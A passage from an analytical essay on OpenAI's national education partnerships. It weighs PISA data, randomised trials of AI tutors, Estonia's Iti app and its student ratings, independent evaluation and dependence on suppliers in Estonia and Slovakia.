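Hong suggests there may be a "Goldilocks effect", in which moderate use is better than too little or too much. But the OECD also found that students who use AI weekly are generally among the most motivated to learn. They may do well because they are the sort of students who plan their week, so a government that required every student to use AI weekly shouldn't expect the same scores. Motivation isn't the whole explanation, though, because daily users of AI "to help me learn" are similarly motivated and still score lower.

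The OECD says the relationship between AI use and lower scores does not necessarily mean that AI lowers scores, and may reflect who adopts AI and how. Some coverage still presented the relationship as causal. Hong's article begins by reporting that PISA found AI had led to lower scores and a decline in several skills, then quotes the OECD's warning against that conclusion a few paragraphs later.

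Comparisons between countries are no more conclusive. Countries where students use AI more for schoolwork tend to have lower science scores, but differences in use account for only about 16% of the variation in scores. Singapore has heavy use and very high scores, while Japan and Estonia have high scores and more limited use. Estonia's science score of 527 was the highest in Europe, and its students took the test before AI Leap had given any of them its learning app.

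The OECD (2026) plans to publish the full results of its Learning in the Digital World assessment, part of the same round of tests, in May 2027. Until then, the PISA figures are a reason to worry about AI and to run trials, but they can't show how much of the 20 points would disappear if students stopped using it.

### Students who practised checking AI

One PISA result seems to support OpenAI's recommendation directly. About six in ten students said their school lessons had included assessing the quality of AI-generated information. Of these, 46% had done so sometimes, 33% often and 22% very often. About eight in ten students had assessed information they found online.

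Among students who had assessed AI output in lessons, those who used AI at least weekly to help them learn scored slightly higher than non-users and occasional users. Schleicher repeats this finding, and the OECD takes it as a sign that wider access to AI is unlikely to help without guidance on how to use it.

According to a footnote in the OECD's chapter, the average association between assessing AI output and science scores disappeared once the OECD accounted for the socio-economic profile of students and their schools. The association between scores and assessing online information in general remained. Disadvantaged students were also less likely to have had lessons on AI output, so the higher scores may partly reflect which schools offer those lessons.

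The OECD suggests that judging AI output may require both general critical reading and some knowledge of how AI produces text, so practice without that knowledge might achieve little. The lessons may also have been too few or too shallow to affect a science score. The figures show how often students had such tasks but not how demanding they were, so spending five minutes on a chatbot's answer could count as a task.

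### Schleicher's caution and OpenAI's conclusion

Schleicher calls the PISA data a "mixed bag" at best. He thinks generative AI can support learning under certain conditions but often fails to in practice. He describes it as an amplifier that is useful when it explains, prompts and corrects, but harmful when it lets students skip the work. He therefore advises using it with caution.

The PISA data provide no evidence for or against OpenAI's conclusion that teachers become more important as AI improves, because this was the first round in which the OECD asked about AI use. The OECD (2026) summarizes the findings more bluntly on its website, saying that higher-performing students tend to be those who do not use AI.

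Schleicher and OpenAI disagree most over what to do while the evidence is missing. Schleicher points out that few countries would give millions of children a new vaccine before rigorous trials, yet schools often adopt technology first and find out later whether it works. OpenAI wants governments to evaluate AI while they introduce it. AI Leap did this in its first year, when it covered every upper secondary school while a trial ran alongside.

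The vaccine comparison is a good argument against a ministry buying accounts for every student. It applies less well to what students already do at home, since they started without the ministry's approval and won't stop while researchers finish their trials. A cautious government could therefore teach students how to use AI now and delay any large purchase. OpenAI's own evidence gives it little reason to do otherwise.

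### The Bocconi trial

OpenAI has evidence from a randomised trial it ran with Bocconi University in Milan. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in August. The trial involved 1,053 first-year students of economics, management and finance in 13 classes. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to receive access to ChatGPT, training in causal reasoning, both or neither.

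The training was a short game with worked examples and 12 questions. Students practised setting out a chain of causes and explaining why each link should hold and when it would fail. The other students played a similar game without the instruction or feedback.

Everyone then wrote up to 180 words of advice for the university's merchandise shop on how to make more former students aware of it and get them to use it. Three trained master's students marked each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers also compared the answers with advice from three experts and measured how many ideas the answers contained and how varied those ideas were.

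| Group | Students | Average mark | Ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 249 | 2.09 | Baseline |
| Reasoning training | 256 | The same or slightly lower | More varied |
| ChatGPT | 197 | About 2.95 | More of them, with little change in variety |
| Both | 351 | Similar to ChatGPT alone | More of them, and more varied |

ChatGPT raised the mark by 0.86 points, a large effect on a five-point scale, and made the answers more like the experts'. Part of the gain came from more ideas and clearer logic. But 0.36 points remained after the researchers accounted for these and for writing style, so ChatGPT seems to have improved the advice itself as well as the prose.

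The training changed other things. Trained students more often said why an idea should work, by about 0.55 standard deviations, and when it might fail, by about 0.85. (A standard deviation measures how much students typically differ from one another.) The markers gave them no credit for this. Their rubric rewarded conventional marketing advice, and answers that strayed from it tended to lose marks.

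Each group had only three or four classes, so one unusually good class could shift a group's average. That is a reason to doubt the smaller effects, but it gives little reason to doubt an effect as large as 0.86 points.

The trial did not test unaided learning. Students with ChatGPT had it open while they wrote the answer the markers judged, so their marks are like the 78 for the Weimar essay. Asirvatham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the better advice reflects knowledge that students kept or "output they procured without acquiring anything".

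OpenAI is less careful in its post about the trial. It says AI helped students close an "expertise gap", but the gain in expertise was in the text they handed in. It also says students weren't simply handing over the assignment, because they had to decide what to ask and what to use. But anyone who pastes in the question and copies the reply also makes those decisions. The trial wasn't designed to trace how much thinking the students did.

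More encouragingly, students who had both the training and ChatGPT still produced more varied ideas than those with neither, so having a chatbot didn't stop them from using what they had learned. But they had learned it only minutes earlier. One more class session a month later, with a new assignment and half of each group working without ChatGPT, would have shown whether the training lasted and whether anyone had learned marketing from the chatbot.

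### Trials that took the AI away

Few trials include a test that students take unaided. Stanford University's SCALE programme had collected more than 800 papers on AI in schools by October 2025. Its report *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (March 2026) found only 20 high-quality studies of cause and effect among them. Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) updated the review in November with papers from the following nine months, which brought the number of high-quality studies to 52.

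The March review found that students often do better work while they have AI, but the gains can weaken or disappear when they are tested without it. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* reports that the gains sometimes reverse. More than half of the 52 studies are new since then, so the balance of evidence could still shift. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) also warns against applying the results to American schools in general, since only five of the new studies of students took place there. European ministries should be at least as careful about applying them to their own schools.

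In slides on the Israeli education ministry's website, Schleicher asks whether doing better with a general-purpose tool automatically leads to learning. The best-known trial on that question is Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), which Asirvatham and colleagues also cite. It involved nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. After a teacher went over a maths topic, some classes practised with their books and notes, some with a plain version of GPT-4, and some with a version set up as a tutor, which had hints written by teachers and instructions not to give away the answer. All the students then took an exam on the same material without AI.

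Students with plain GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower in the exam than students who never had AI. Students with the tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. The table shows the scores those percentages would give if students without AI scored 30 in practice and 60 in the exam.

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 30 | 60 |
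| Plain GPT-4 | 44 | 50 |
| GPT-4 as a tutor | 68 | About 60 |

The exam showed that plain GPT-4 harmed students' learning and that the other version made no clear difference. A school that looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that both versions worked. The students who used plain GPT-4 did not think they had learned less than the others.

The tutor made no difference in the exam. Its hints prevented the damage, which matters if students will use a chatbot whatever their school decides, but a ministry buying tutors for every student would presumably hope for an improvement.

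*AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 194 Harvard physics students had one lesson with a carefully designed AI tutor and another in class. Judging by tests before and after each lesson, they learned more than twice as much from the tutor, and usually in less time. The second test came straight after the lesson, so the result doesn't show how much they remembered later. Harvard students may also be unusually good at learning from a tutor that expects them to work.

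The two trials differ in what AI replaced. In Turkey, students used it to practise after a teacher had explained the topic. At Harvard, the AI tutor also gave the explanation, following steps the instructors had planned. AI may help more when a student would otherwise have no good explanation, as is often the case with homework. The difference in quality between the two tools may also matter, and more recent models could do better than either.

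Another trial supports guidance from people. J-PAL, an international network of researchers who run randomised trials of social programmes, describes an experiment in Chile in *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*. The experiment is closer to OpenAI's recommendation than anything in the Bocconi trial, and is much better evidence than ThinkYoung's comparison of students with and without a teacher's guidance. However, the students were at college, and a 15-year-old who has to be in the classroom may respond differently from someone who chose the course.

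Together, the trials support part of OpenAI's fifth step, that AI supports learning when students use it well. They also show that the effect depends heavily on the tool. Of the tools tested, the plain chatbot that did harm in Turkey is the closest to what most students have at home. OpenAI's study mode is closer to the tutor, but students who tire of its questions can turn it off.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* reports that the company's research on study mode found promising gains in performance, and asks how to assess a learner's progress over time. According to Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026), OpenAI thinks what really matters is whether such gains last. Most of the results OpenAI relies on still don't measure this.

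### Estonia's student app

Estonia has tried to avoid the harm by changing the tool. AI Leap's learning app for students, Iti, is based on ChatGPT but is meant to help students reach their own answers. According to Apolitical, when a student requests an essay about the Greek gods, ChatGPT writes it, while Iti first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time.

Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for how the app, Iti, should behave, and the developers continuously test the app against them. In a good reply, Iti might help the student plan, prompt them to find their own mistake, ask them to explain their reasoning or suggest a way to practise in a new setting. It should also reassure students that confusion is part of learning. Iti gives short answers and writes only in Estonian, except in language lessons.

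A student writing the Weimar essay might ask Iti why the republic collapsed. Iti could respond by asking which causes the student already knows, then which mattered most, and then what would have had to be different for the republic to survive. By the end, the student would have worked out most of a plan themselves. A student who knew nothing about the topic would get stuck at the first question, though, and would need an explanation before more questions could help.

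About 900 students tested the app between October and December 2025. Apolitical reports that their reaction was encouraging and that they liked being asked questions. By March 2026, about two months after the app's national release, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them used it weekly.

Roughly 39% of the programme's 20,000 students therefore had an account, and a little under 19% used it weekly. That is a reasonable start for a voluntary app that gives students more work, but it limits the app's overall effect. If weekly use added 5 points to a student's mark on an unaided test, the average across all 20,000 would rise by less than 1 point.

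Use of the app also varied between schools. In interviews at five schools, which Õpetajate Leht published in June, the main reasons were how much schools had told students about the app and how interested the students were. An AI Leap intern did the interviews, so students may have held back criticism.

### A score of −27.5

Students then gave Iti lukewarm ratings. Park's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* reports a satisfaction score of 3.07 out of 5, from 182 responses, and a net promoter score of −27.5.

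A net promoter score comes from asking people how likely they are to recommend something, on a scale from 0 to 10. People who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, those who answer 7 or 8 are passive, and those at 6 or below are detractors. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so it can range from −100 to 100.

If all 182 students answered the question, a score of −27.5 means that there were 50 more detractors than promoters. The same score could come from 50 detractors and 132 passives, with most students finding the app acceptable, or from 116 detractors and 66 promoters, with students sharply divided. AI Leap would need to respond differently in each case.

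The scale is also harsh for a homework app. A student who rates the app 6 out of 10 counts as a detractor, just like one who rates it 0. Few teenagers would urge their friends to try such an app, even if they found it useful. The satisfaction rating of 3.07 is just above the middle of a 1 to 5 scale, which suggests indifference more than dislike.

The 182 respondents are about 2% of the students who had accounts in March and less than 1% of all students in the programme. If the sample were random and had the example's 36 promoters and 86 detractors, the net promoter score of −27.5 would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so chance alone would not make it positive.

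As with AI Leap's teacher survey, who chose to answer could matter much more. Annoyed students have a reason to complain, but weekly users of the app may be the easiest to reach, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger without knowing how AI Leap found its respondents. AI Leap could send a short questionnaire to 500 randomly chosen account holders and follow up with those who don't reply. This would be more informative than thousands of responses from people who chose to answer.

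The 900 testers and the 182 respondents may differ because testers know that the product isn't finished and that the developers want their opinion, which makes them more forgiving than a student with an essay due in the morning.

Students might dislike an app that helps them learn because thinking is tiring. Another question is annoying right away, while the benefit of thinking it through comes weeks later in a test. A smooth explanation can also feel more like learning than struggling with a problem does. The students in Turkey who used plain GPT-4 didn't realize it had harmed their learning, and they might well have rated it above the tutor. Estonian students also know that ordinary ChatGPT will write their essays for them.

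But an app can also get low ratings because it isn't very good. Students in the Õpetajate Leht interviews said that Iti explained things well and made them think. But they complained that its guiding questions were too simple and that it sometimes made things up, as ordinary chatbots do. Its refusal to give answers led some students to think and irritated others.

These complaints call for different responses. If students dislike Iti because it won't write their essay, the app is working as intended. If they dislike it because it asks what their essay is for after they have already written a plan, it is wasting their time and probably not teaching them much. Its rule of replying in Estonian may also put off students who prefer to work in another language. A single satisfaction rating doesn't separate these reasons.

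AI Leap can't ignore the ratings even if the app turns out to improve learning, because students can close it and open ChatGPT. It might do better with a version that asks fewer questions and keeps more of its users. For instance, Iti could give a full explanation after a student has made two serious attempts. Some students would type nonsense twice to get it. A test taken without AI, unlike a satisfaction survey, could show whether the rest learned more or less than with the stricter version.

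## Independent evaluation and the supplier's role

Whoever runs such a test must be free to publish a bad result. According to Park's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*, OpenAI's advice to governments includes using evaluations that the supplier cannot veto and clearly separating adoption signals from learning outcomes.

A supplier can usually block an awkward finding without a formal veto. It can insist on approving papers before publication, take months to hand over data, or send only totals that nobody can check. It can also replace the product halfway through a study and then dismiss the results because they concern an old version. A government that wants to follow OpenAI's advice has to rule out each of these practices in the contract, preferably before its schools depend on the software.

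### What OpenAI's country results measure

The table sorts the country results that OpenAI published in May by what they measure.

| Country | What OpenAI reported | What it measures | What would show learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | Over 1 million students and 100,000 teachers have used Siraj | Use | Unaided marks of students with and without Siraj |
| Kazakhstan | 84,000 educators trained, 1.5 million prompts in a month, 9 in 10 find ChatGPT Edu useful | Attendance, use and opinion | Unaided marks of trained and untrained teachers' students |
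| Slovakia | More than 9 in 10 university educators feel more productive | Opinion | What trainee teachers know at the end of their course |
| Estonia | ChatGPT Edu reaches over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers | Access | The results of the study now under way |

No learning outcomes remain after the sorting. OpenAI reported from Greece that its accelerator had chosen 21 start-ups from 240 applications, which has little to do with schools.

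Some of these figures are generous even as measures of adoption. Apolitical counted 7,700 Estonian students with activated accounts in March. Unless that number more than doubled in two months, "reaches over 20,000" refers to students who could have had the app, most of whom hadn't opened it.

By 30 October, Slovak schools had ordered almost 150,000 AI licences, according to Teraz.sk's *Školy si objednali už takmer 150.000 AI licencií* (2026). That is nearly two for each of the country's roughly 80,000 primary and secondary teachers, probably because the same teacher can have licences for several products. Noviny.sk's *ChatGPT, Gemini či Copilot zadarmo?* (2026) lists four that schools can order free of charge for teachers and other professional staff: ChatGPT, Mistral, Gemini and Copilot. A teacher who orders all four but uses only one would count four times.

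Adoption figures are useful because an app can't help people who don't use it. If use fell sharply after the first month, a ministry should find out why before paying for a trial. But a heavily used app can still do harm, as the trial in Turkey showed.

Independent evidence is also scarce among other suppliers. Apfel's *Study*, an article for EdSurge, reports that the American non-profit EdReports reviewed ten suppliers of teaching materials and found only one that offered third-party evidence that its AI features improved results. EdReports also found that suppliers update their AI behind the scenes, so a school can't be sure it is using the version that was tested.

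### What independence requires

Paying for a study gives a company influence even if it never interferes, because researchers who hope for another grant have a reason to favor the company. The simplest solution is for the ministry to pay. If it can't afford to, the supplier could contribute to a fund that the ministry controls and have no say in who receives the money.

Control of the data is harder to arrange. To study the Weimar essay, researchers would need the students' marks from the school and records of their chatbot requests from the supplier. They would have to match the two for each student, using codes in place of names. If the supplier sent only averages, they couldn't tell whether the students who had asked for a whole essay were the ones who failed the test. The contract should therefore entitle the researchers to the coded records by a fixed date.

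A supplier can also make its product look better through its choice of what to measure, without falsifying anything. Suppose a study tracks 20 unrelated outcomes, from essay marks to confidence, and the product affects none of them. At the usual 5% threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one outcome will show a significant improvement. A company that chose its headline result after seeing the data could truthfully report that improvement as a success. Researchers can prevent this by publishing their main outcome and method of analysis before they see any data.

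The right to publish matters most when a company works with many countries at once. OpenAI's launch post for Education for Countries describes a network of partners who share what they have learned and "highlight successful deployments". If ten countries each ran a trial of a product that had no effect, with a typical chance error of 0.1 standard deviations, about half would find a small gain by luck. If only those countries announced their results, the average announced gain would be 0.08 standard deviations, and a minister in an eleventh country might reasonably think that the product worked.

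OpenAI also wants its research with governments to inform the design of future technology. Students benefit if the company learns which version of study mode teaches better. But a ministry needs to know whether to buy any version, and work from OpenAI's Learning Lab, its in-house research effort on AI and learning, could compare the versions very well without settling that.

### The Estonian study

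The research in Estonia is OpenAI's best chance of producing evidence about learning outcomes. When OpenAI announced the aims of its study with AI Leap, the University of Tartu and Stanford in May, it didn't mention who pays for the study, who holds the data or who chose the outcomes. Its promise to make the findings public is welcome, but a stronger promise would let Tartu and Stanford publish their findings whether or not OpenAI agrees with them.

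The University of Tartu helped to build Iti and helped OpenAI to create the tools for measuring what students learn. It is also an OpenAI customer. University of Tartu's *ChatGPT Education*, a help page for its staff, mentions a one-year agreement for ChatGPT Edu that runs until 5 December 2026. If Tartu's researchers found that Iti didn't help students, they would be reporting the failure of an app their own university helped to build. None of this suggests that they would hide a bad result, and Estonia, with 1.4 million people, has few other universities that could do the work.

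A third university could ease that worry by repeating the analysis from the coded data. Stanford's part in the study also helps, because its SCALE programme has already published reviews that are awkward for the industry.

The study's sample of more than 20,000 students is less informative than its size suggests, because AI Leap covered all 154 upper secondary schools in its first year and left no similar Estonian schools for comparison. Any trial has to create a comparison group inside the programme, for instance by having half the schools promote Iti heavily while the rest only offer it.

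Suppose 77 schools promoted the app and 30% of their students used it every week, compared with 10% in 77 schools that didn't promote it. With 130 students per school and a correlation of 0.1 between schoolmates' marks, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.15 standard deviations. But the promotion would have led only one student in five to use the app weekly, so Iti would have to raise those students' marks by about 0.74 standard deviations to produce that average difference. That is more than most tutoring by people achieves. If the researchers could use earlier marks to explain three-quarters of the variation, they could detect an effect half that size, which would still be large for an app.

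The vocational schools waiting to join AI Leap offer a better opportunity for evaluation. If AI Leap chose at random which of them started next, those still waiting would be a fair comparison group, and nobody would wait longer overall than they do now.

### The Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite

OpenAI's Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite is a set of tools meant to track how learners progress over time as they use AI. OpenAI argues that most research relies on "narrow performance signals" such as test scores, and that these don't capture how students learn with AI in real settings or how their use of it affects later results.

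This is partly right, because one exam can't show whether students will remember the material in June or have become more willing to tackle a hard problem. But records of students' ChatGPT conversations, the evidence OpenAI can collect most easily, have a worse limitation, because they cover only the time when students have help. A student whose questions about the Weimar Republic become sharper over a term may have learned some history or how to prompt a chatbot. A test without AI can show whether the student learned the history. It also allows comparison with students who never use ChatGPT and so leave no conversations to analyse.

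OpenAI says that its country partnerships begin as research projects that use the suite. If the suite misses something, every country will miss it too, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A ministry could guard against this cheaply by adding one test that students take without AI, set by its own exam board and marked by people who don't know which students had used AI.

OpenAI does not yet have an answer to the question it built the suite to address. Six months after announcing the Estonian study, it had no results to report. The delay isn't suspicious in itself, since students had the app for less than five months of the first school year and a study of lasting knowledge takes time. But governments now considering a partnership have to decide without the results.

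### Twelve risks in Estonia

The AI Leap Foundation also commissioned a risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics. The work ran from 22 January to 30 June 2026. AI Leap says the assessment was meant to identify risks early, but students received the Iti app in late January, so the experts were assessing it while schools were already using it.

Margit Sutrop, a professor of practical philosophy, and Katrin Laas-Mikko, a specialist in AI ethics, led the work. Their team included two researchers from the technology company Cybernetica, a legal officer from the European Commission's AI Office and a professor of media studies. They read the programme's documents and interviewed the people who run it. For each risk, they assessed the causes and consequences, described what AI Leap was already doing and what else it could do, and named who should be responsible.

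| Educational risks | Societal risks | Technology and governance risks |
|---|---|---|
| The app doesn't serve the goals of Estonian education | It weakens the Estonian language and culture | Students' or teachers' data leak |
| It undermines honest learning and reliable marking | It conveys values that conflict with those of the Estonian state | A supplier raises its prices |
| It weakens the teacher's lead and relationship with students | Students treat AI as a person and withdraw from people | A service fails and disrupts teaching |
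| It adds to teachers' workload and fatigue | | A home-built app is worse or less secure than a foreign one |
| Schools can't meet their legal duties for an app they don't control | | |

The experts' main conclusion was that AI can strengthen Estonian education only if educational goals guide the technology. They recommended judging the app by whether it supports deep learning, students' wider development, teachers' professionalism and the values of Estonian education. The numbers of accounts and prompts would matter little by that standard. They also want regular checks on the programme's actual effect on learning, teachers' work, equality, language and culture, according to *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026), an AI Leap press release published by Õpetajate Leht.

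The assessment, which AI Leap calls independent, is only partly so by the tests above, because the foundation commissioned it and announced the results, and the university had helped to build the app. The experts nevertheless told the foundation that the app might fail to support the goals of Estonian education, and the foundation published that on its website. An assessment of this kind can't show how often any of the 12 things happen.

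### Depending on one supplier

Value drift, as the experts call it, is a risk because an outside company controls the app. Suppose a student asks Iti how Estonia became part of the Soviet Union in 1940. Estonia regards this as an illegal occupation. A chatbot trained mostly on foreign texts might present occupation and voluntary accession as two respectable opinions, and might start doing so after an update nobody in Estonia requested. AI Leap and the Institute of the Estonian Language are already evaluating how well language models fit the country's language and culture. Asking the app the same few hundred questions after every update would catch most such changes. The list of questions would also need some independence from the government, because a future government could use it to impose its own version of history.

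Slovakia's purchase gives an idea of how a price rise could affect AI Leap's budget. In January, Slovakia's education ministry bought 20,000 ChatGPT Edu licences for about €1.57 million, or roughly €79 each, according to TASR's *Education Ministry Buys 20,000 ChatGPT-Edu Licences For Teachers*. At that price, licences for the 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers in AI Leap's first year would cost about €2 million. Doubling the price would add another €2 million, half of the programme's entire budget for its pilot year. Estonia may pay much less than Slovakia, but a supplier's first price for a national programme is also likely to be its lowest.

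A history teacher can fall back on the textbook during an afternoon's outage. It would be much worse if OpenAI withdrew the model behind Iti, because the developers would have to adapt the app to a new model and retest it on all 19 criteria for how it should behave, possibly in the middle of a school year.

Building a domestic system would give Estonia more control over values and prices, but the experts warn that it could be lower in quality and less secure than a service based on a foreign cloud. If the Estonian app gave clumsy explanations, students would switch to ChatGPT, and the state would have paid for an alternative without solving the original problem.

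As a compromise, Estonia could rent the model but own the criteria, curriculum materials, test questions and student records, and make sure that they all worked with a second company's model. Smith (2026), in *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don’t Need AI Lock-In*, argues that without such precautions, changing AI suppliers means unwinding a whole ecosystem, because a purchase gradually becomes part of how an institution works. At a UNESCO meeting in Paris in September, education ministers similarly called for AI systems that outsiders can audit, data that schools can take with them, and attention to the total cost of ownership.

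### Slovakia and Aricoma

OpenAI's report gives the partnership between Slovakia's education ministry and the IT company Aricoma as an example of a local partnership, and advises counting the full cost. The licence is only part of that. If a teacher's time is worth €15 an hour, a five-hour course costs €75 in teacher time, nearly as much as the ministry paid for each of its first licences.

A local contractor can be useful because it knows the country's schools and language and can send someone to a school where the accounts don't work. Some Estonian schools evidently lacked that help. But the contractor is also a second business with an interest in the project's success. HNonline.sk's *Umelá inteligencia už sedí v laviciach* (2026), a sponsored article tagged "Aricoma EduHub 2026", opens with figures much like ThinkYoung's. It reports that 80% of Slovak pupils use AI tools and 91% of university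 students use them for their studies, yet fewer than a quarter of universities offer training or clear rules. These figures may well be accurate, but a company that sold AI training or software to schools would also want ministers to read them.

Whether this matters depends on what the ministry pays Aricoma for. A fixed fee for technical support would give the company little reason to care how many licences schools ordered, but if it were paid per licence or per trained teacher, it would gain from every order, even unused ones. Either way, the ministry shouldn't rely on Aricoma to judge whether students are learning more.

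Slovakia has been more careful about depending on OpenAI. Schools can choose among four companies' chatbots, and the ministry's AI website, ai.iedu.sk, describes separate partnerships with Microsoft and NVIDIA that began in 2025. If one company raised its prices or had service problems, teachers could switch to another. Offering several chatbots won't show which is best for learning, though, unless the ministry assigns them at random among schools willing to use any of them.

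### The critics' case

The broadest criticism comes from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Its *Recommendations to mitigate risks and harness the benefits of generative AI* (2026) summarises a year-long study by its Center for Universal Education, which concluded that on the current trajectory, the potential risks of generative AI to students overshadow the benefits. This is a judgement about the trajectory, so a single trial with good results wouldn't refute it.

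Some of the harms that worry Brookings wouldn't appear in a trial. Brookings' *AI's future for students is in our hands* asks whether teachers remain credible guides when AI can answer instantly, and why students would bother to engage with classmates. A class could score higher on an unaided history test even though its students had stopped discussing history with each other. OpenAI's distinction between adoption and learning doesn't cover such harms, and the Estonian experts' wider list of risks covers them better. Brookings also holds that the risks are not inevitable and can be changed, and that technology companies have a part in reducing them. Its conclusion is therefore an argument against carrying on as before, but it could be consistent with a careful partnership.

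Another criticism concerns how much of education policy one company should supply. The consultancy Serious Insights describes Education for Countries as a "national AI learning stack" of software, research, certificates and a network of partners. A ministry could defend each part separately, but with all four, the same company provides the tool, helps measure whether it works, certifies the people who use it and brings together the officials who decide whether to buy more.

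This can distort policy even when everyone acts in good faith. Officials who spend two years planning a rollout with a supplier's staff will become good at answering questions about rollouts, such as which teachers should get accounts first. They will have less time to consider whether 15-year-olds should write essays with AI, and they will have no partner with a budget for raising that question. Teachers' unions, parents and universities can raise it, but they usually see the plan after the minister has announced the partnership.

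OpenAI's best reply is that governments remain in charge and that it has told them how to check its work. Few companies advise customers to commission studies that the company can't stop. OpenAI can also point out that a study of 20,000 students is expensive, and that no outsider could do it properly without the supplier's usage data. Its advice would be more convincing if it had included a standard clause in its own partnerships giving researchers access to data and the right to publish, and had made those terms public. Such a clause would do OpenAI little harm if its products work.

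### The rating of ChatGPT for Teens

In October 2026, Common Sense Media gave ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk" rating after testing it with more than 4,000 prompts. Klein (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* that the researchers found the chatbot failed to notify parents promptly of unsafe interactions. Parents can't act on a warning that arrives too late, and some families may have relaxed their supervision because they expected to be warned.

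The rating does not apply to ChatGPT Edu, which schools and ministries set up separately. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* explains that the company automatically gives ChatGPT for Teens to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. The tests were about safety, so they don't show whether either version helps students learn. But many teenagers in OpenAI's partner countries presumably have ChatGPT for Teens at home, and ministers are trusting the same company to make both versions.

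OpenAI had consulted outsiders before the rating made the news. *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures* (Langreo, 2026) covers a panel the company held in Washington on 5 October. The speakers included the head of the American Psychological Association and a director from the Center for Democracy & Technology, and they discussed how to give the industry incentives to develop responsible products. Two days later, OpenAI announced a council of teenagers to advise it on AI. Such meetings can improve a product, but OpenAI chooses the guests and decides what to do with their advice.

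Common Sense Media could test a public chatbot with 4,000 prompts without an invitation because anyone can open an account. ChatGPT Edu is harder to examine because the accounts belong to schools. A ministry could fix this by reserving a few hundred accounts for outside testers and stating in the contract that the testers may publish their findings.

### If students will use AI anyway

Supporters of partnerships can answer that without a flawed school tool, students will usually use a worse one at home. In TASR's *Drucker*, the Slovak education minister Tomáš Drucker cites research in which eight or nine out of ten young people use generative AI, and argues that schools should make sure it doesn't weaken their critical thinking and creativity. Common Sense Media found that 70% of American teenagers use AI for schoolwork, often without any guardrails. A ministry won't bring those figures down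 much by refusing to work with AI companies.

An evaluation should therefore compare a school's tutor with the plain chatbot that students would otherwise have used. By that standard, the GPT-4 tutor in the Turkish trial did well.

The benefit depends on students switching from a plain chatbot to the tutor. In the illustrative exam marks for that trial, students score 60 with no AI or with the tutor, and 50 with a plain chatbot. If 70 students in a year group of 100 already use a plain chatbot, the year group's average is 53. If the school supplies a tutor and all 70 switch to it, the average rises to 60. If none of them switch, and the other 30 take the school's enthusiasm to mean that any chatbot will do and start using a plain one, the average falls to 50.

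Researchers can't tell from the tutor's records which of these is happening, because the records don't show what a student does after switching to a rival chatbot. The Estonian team would have to ask students what else they use, ideally in a survey where neither teachers nor OpenAI can trace answers back to individual students.
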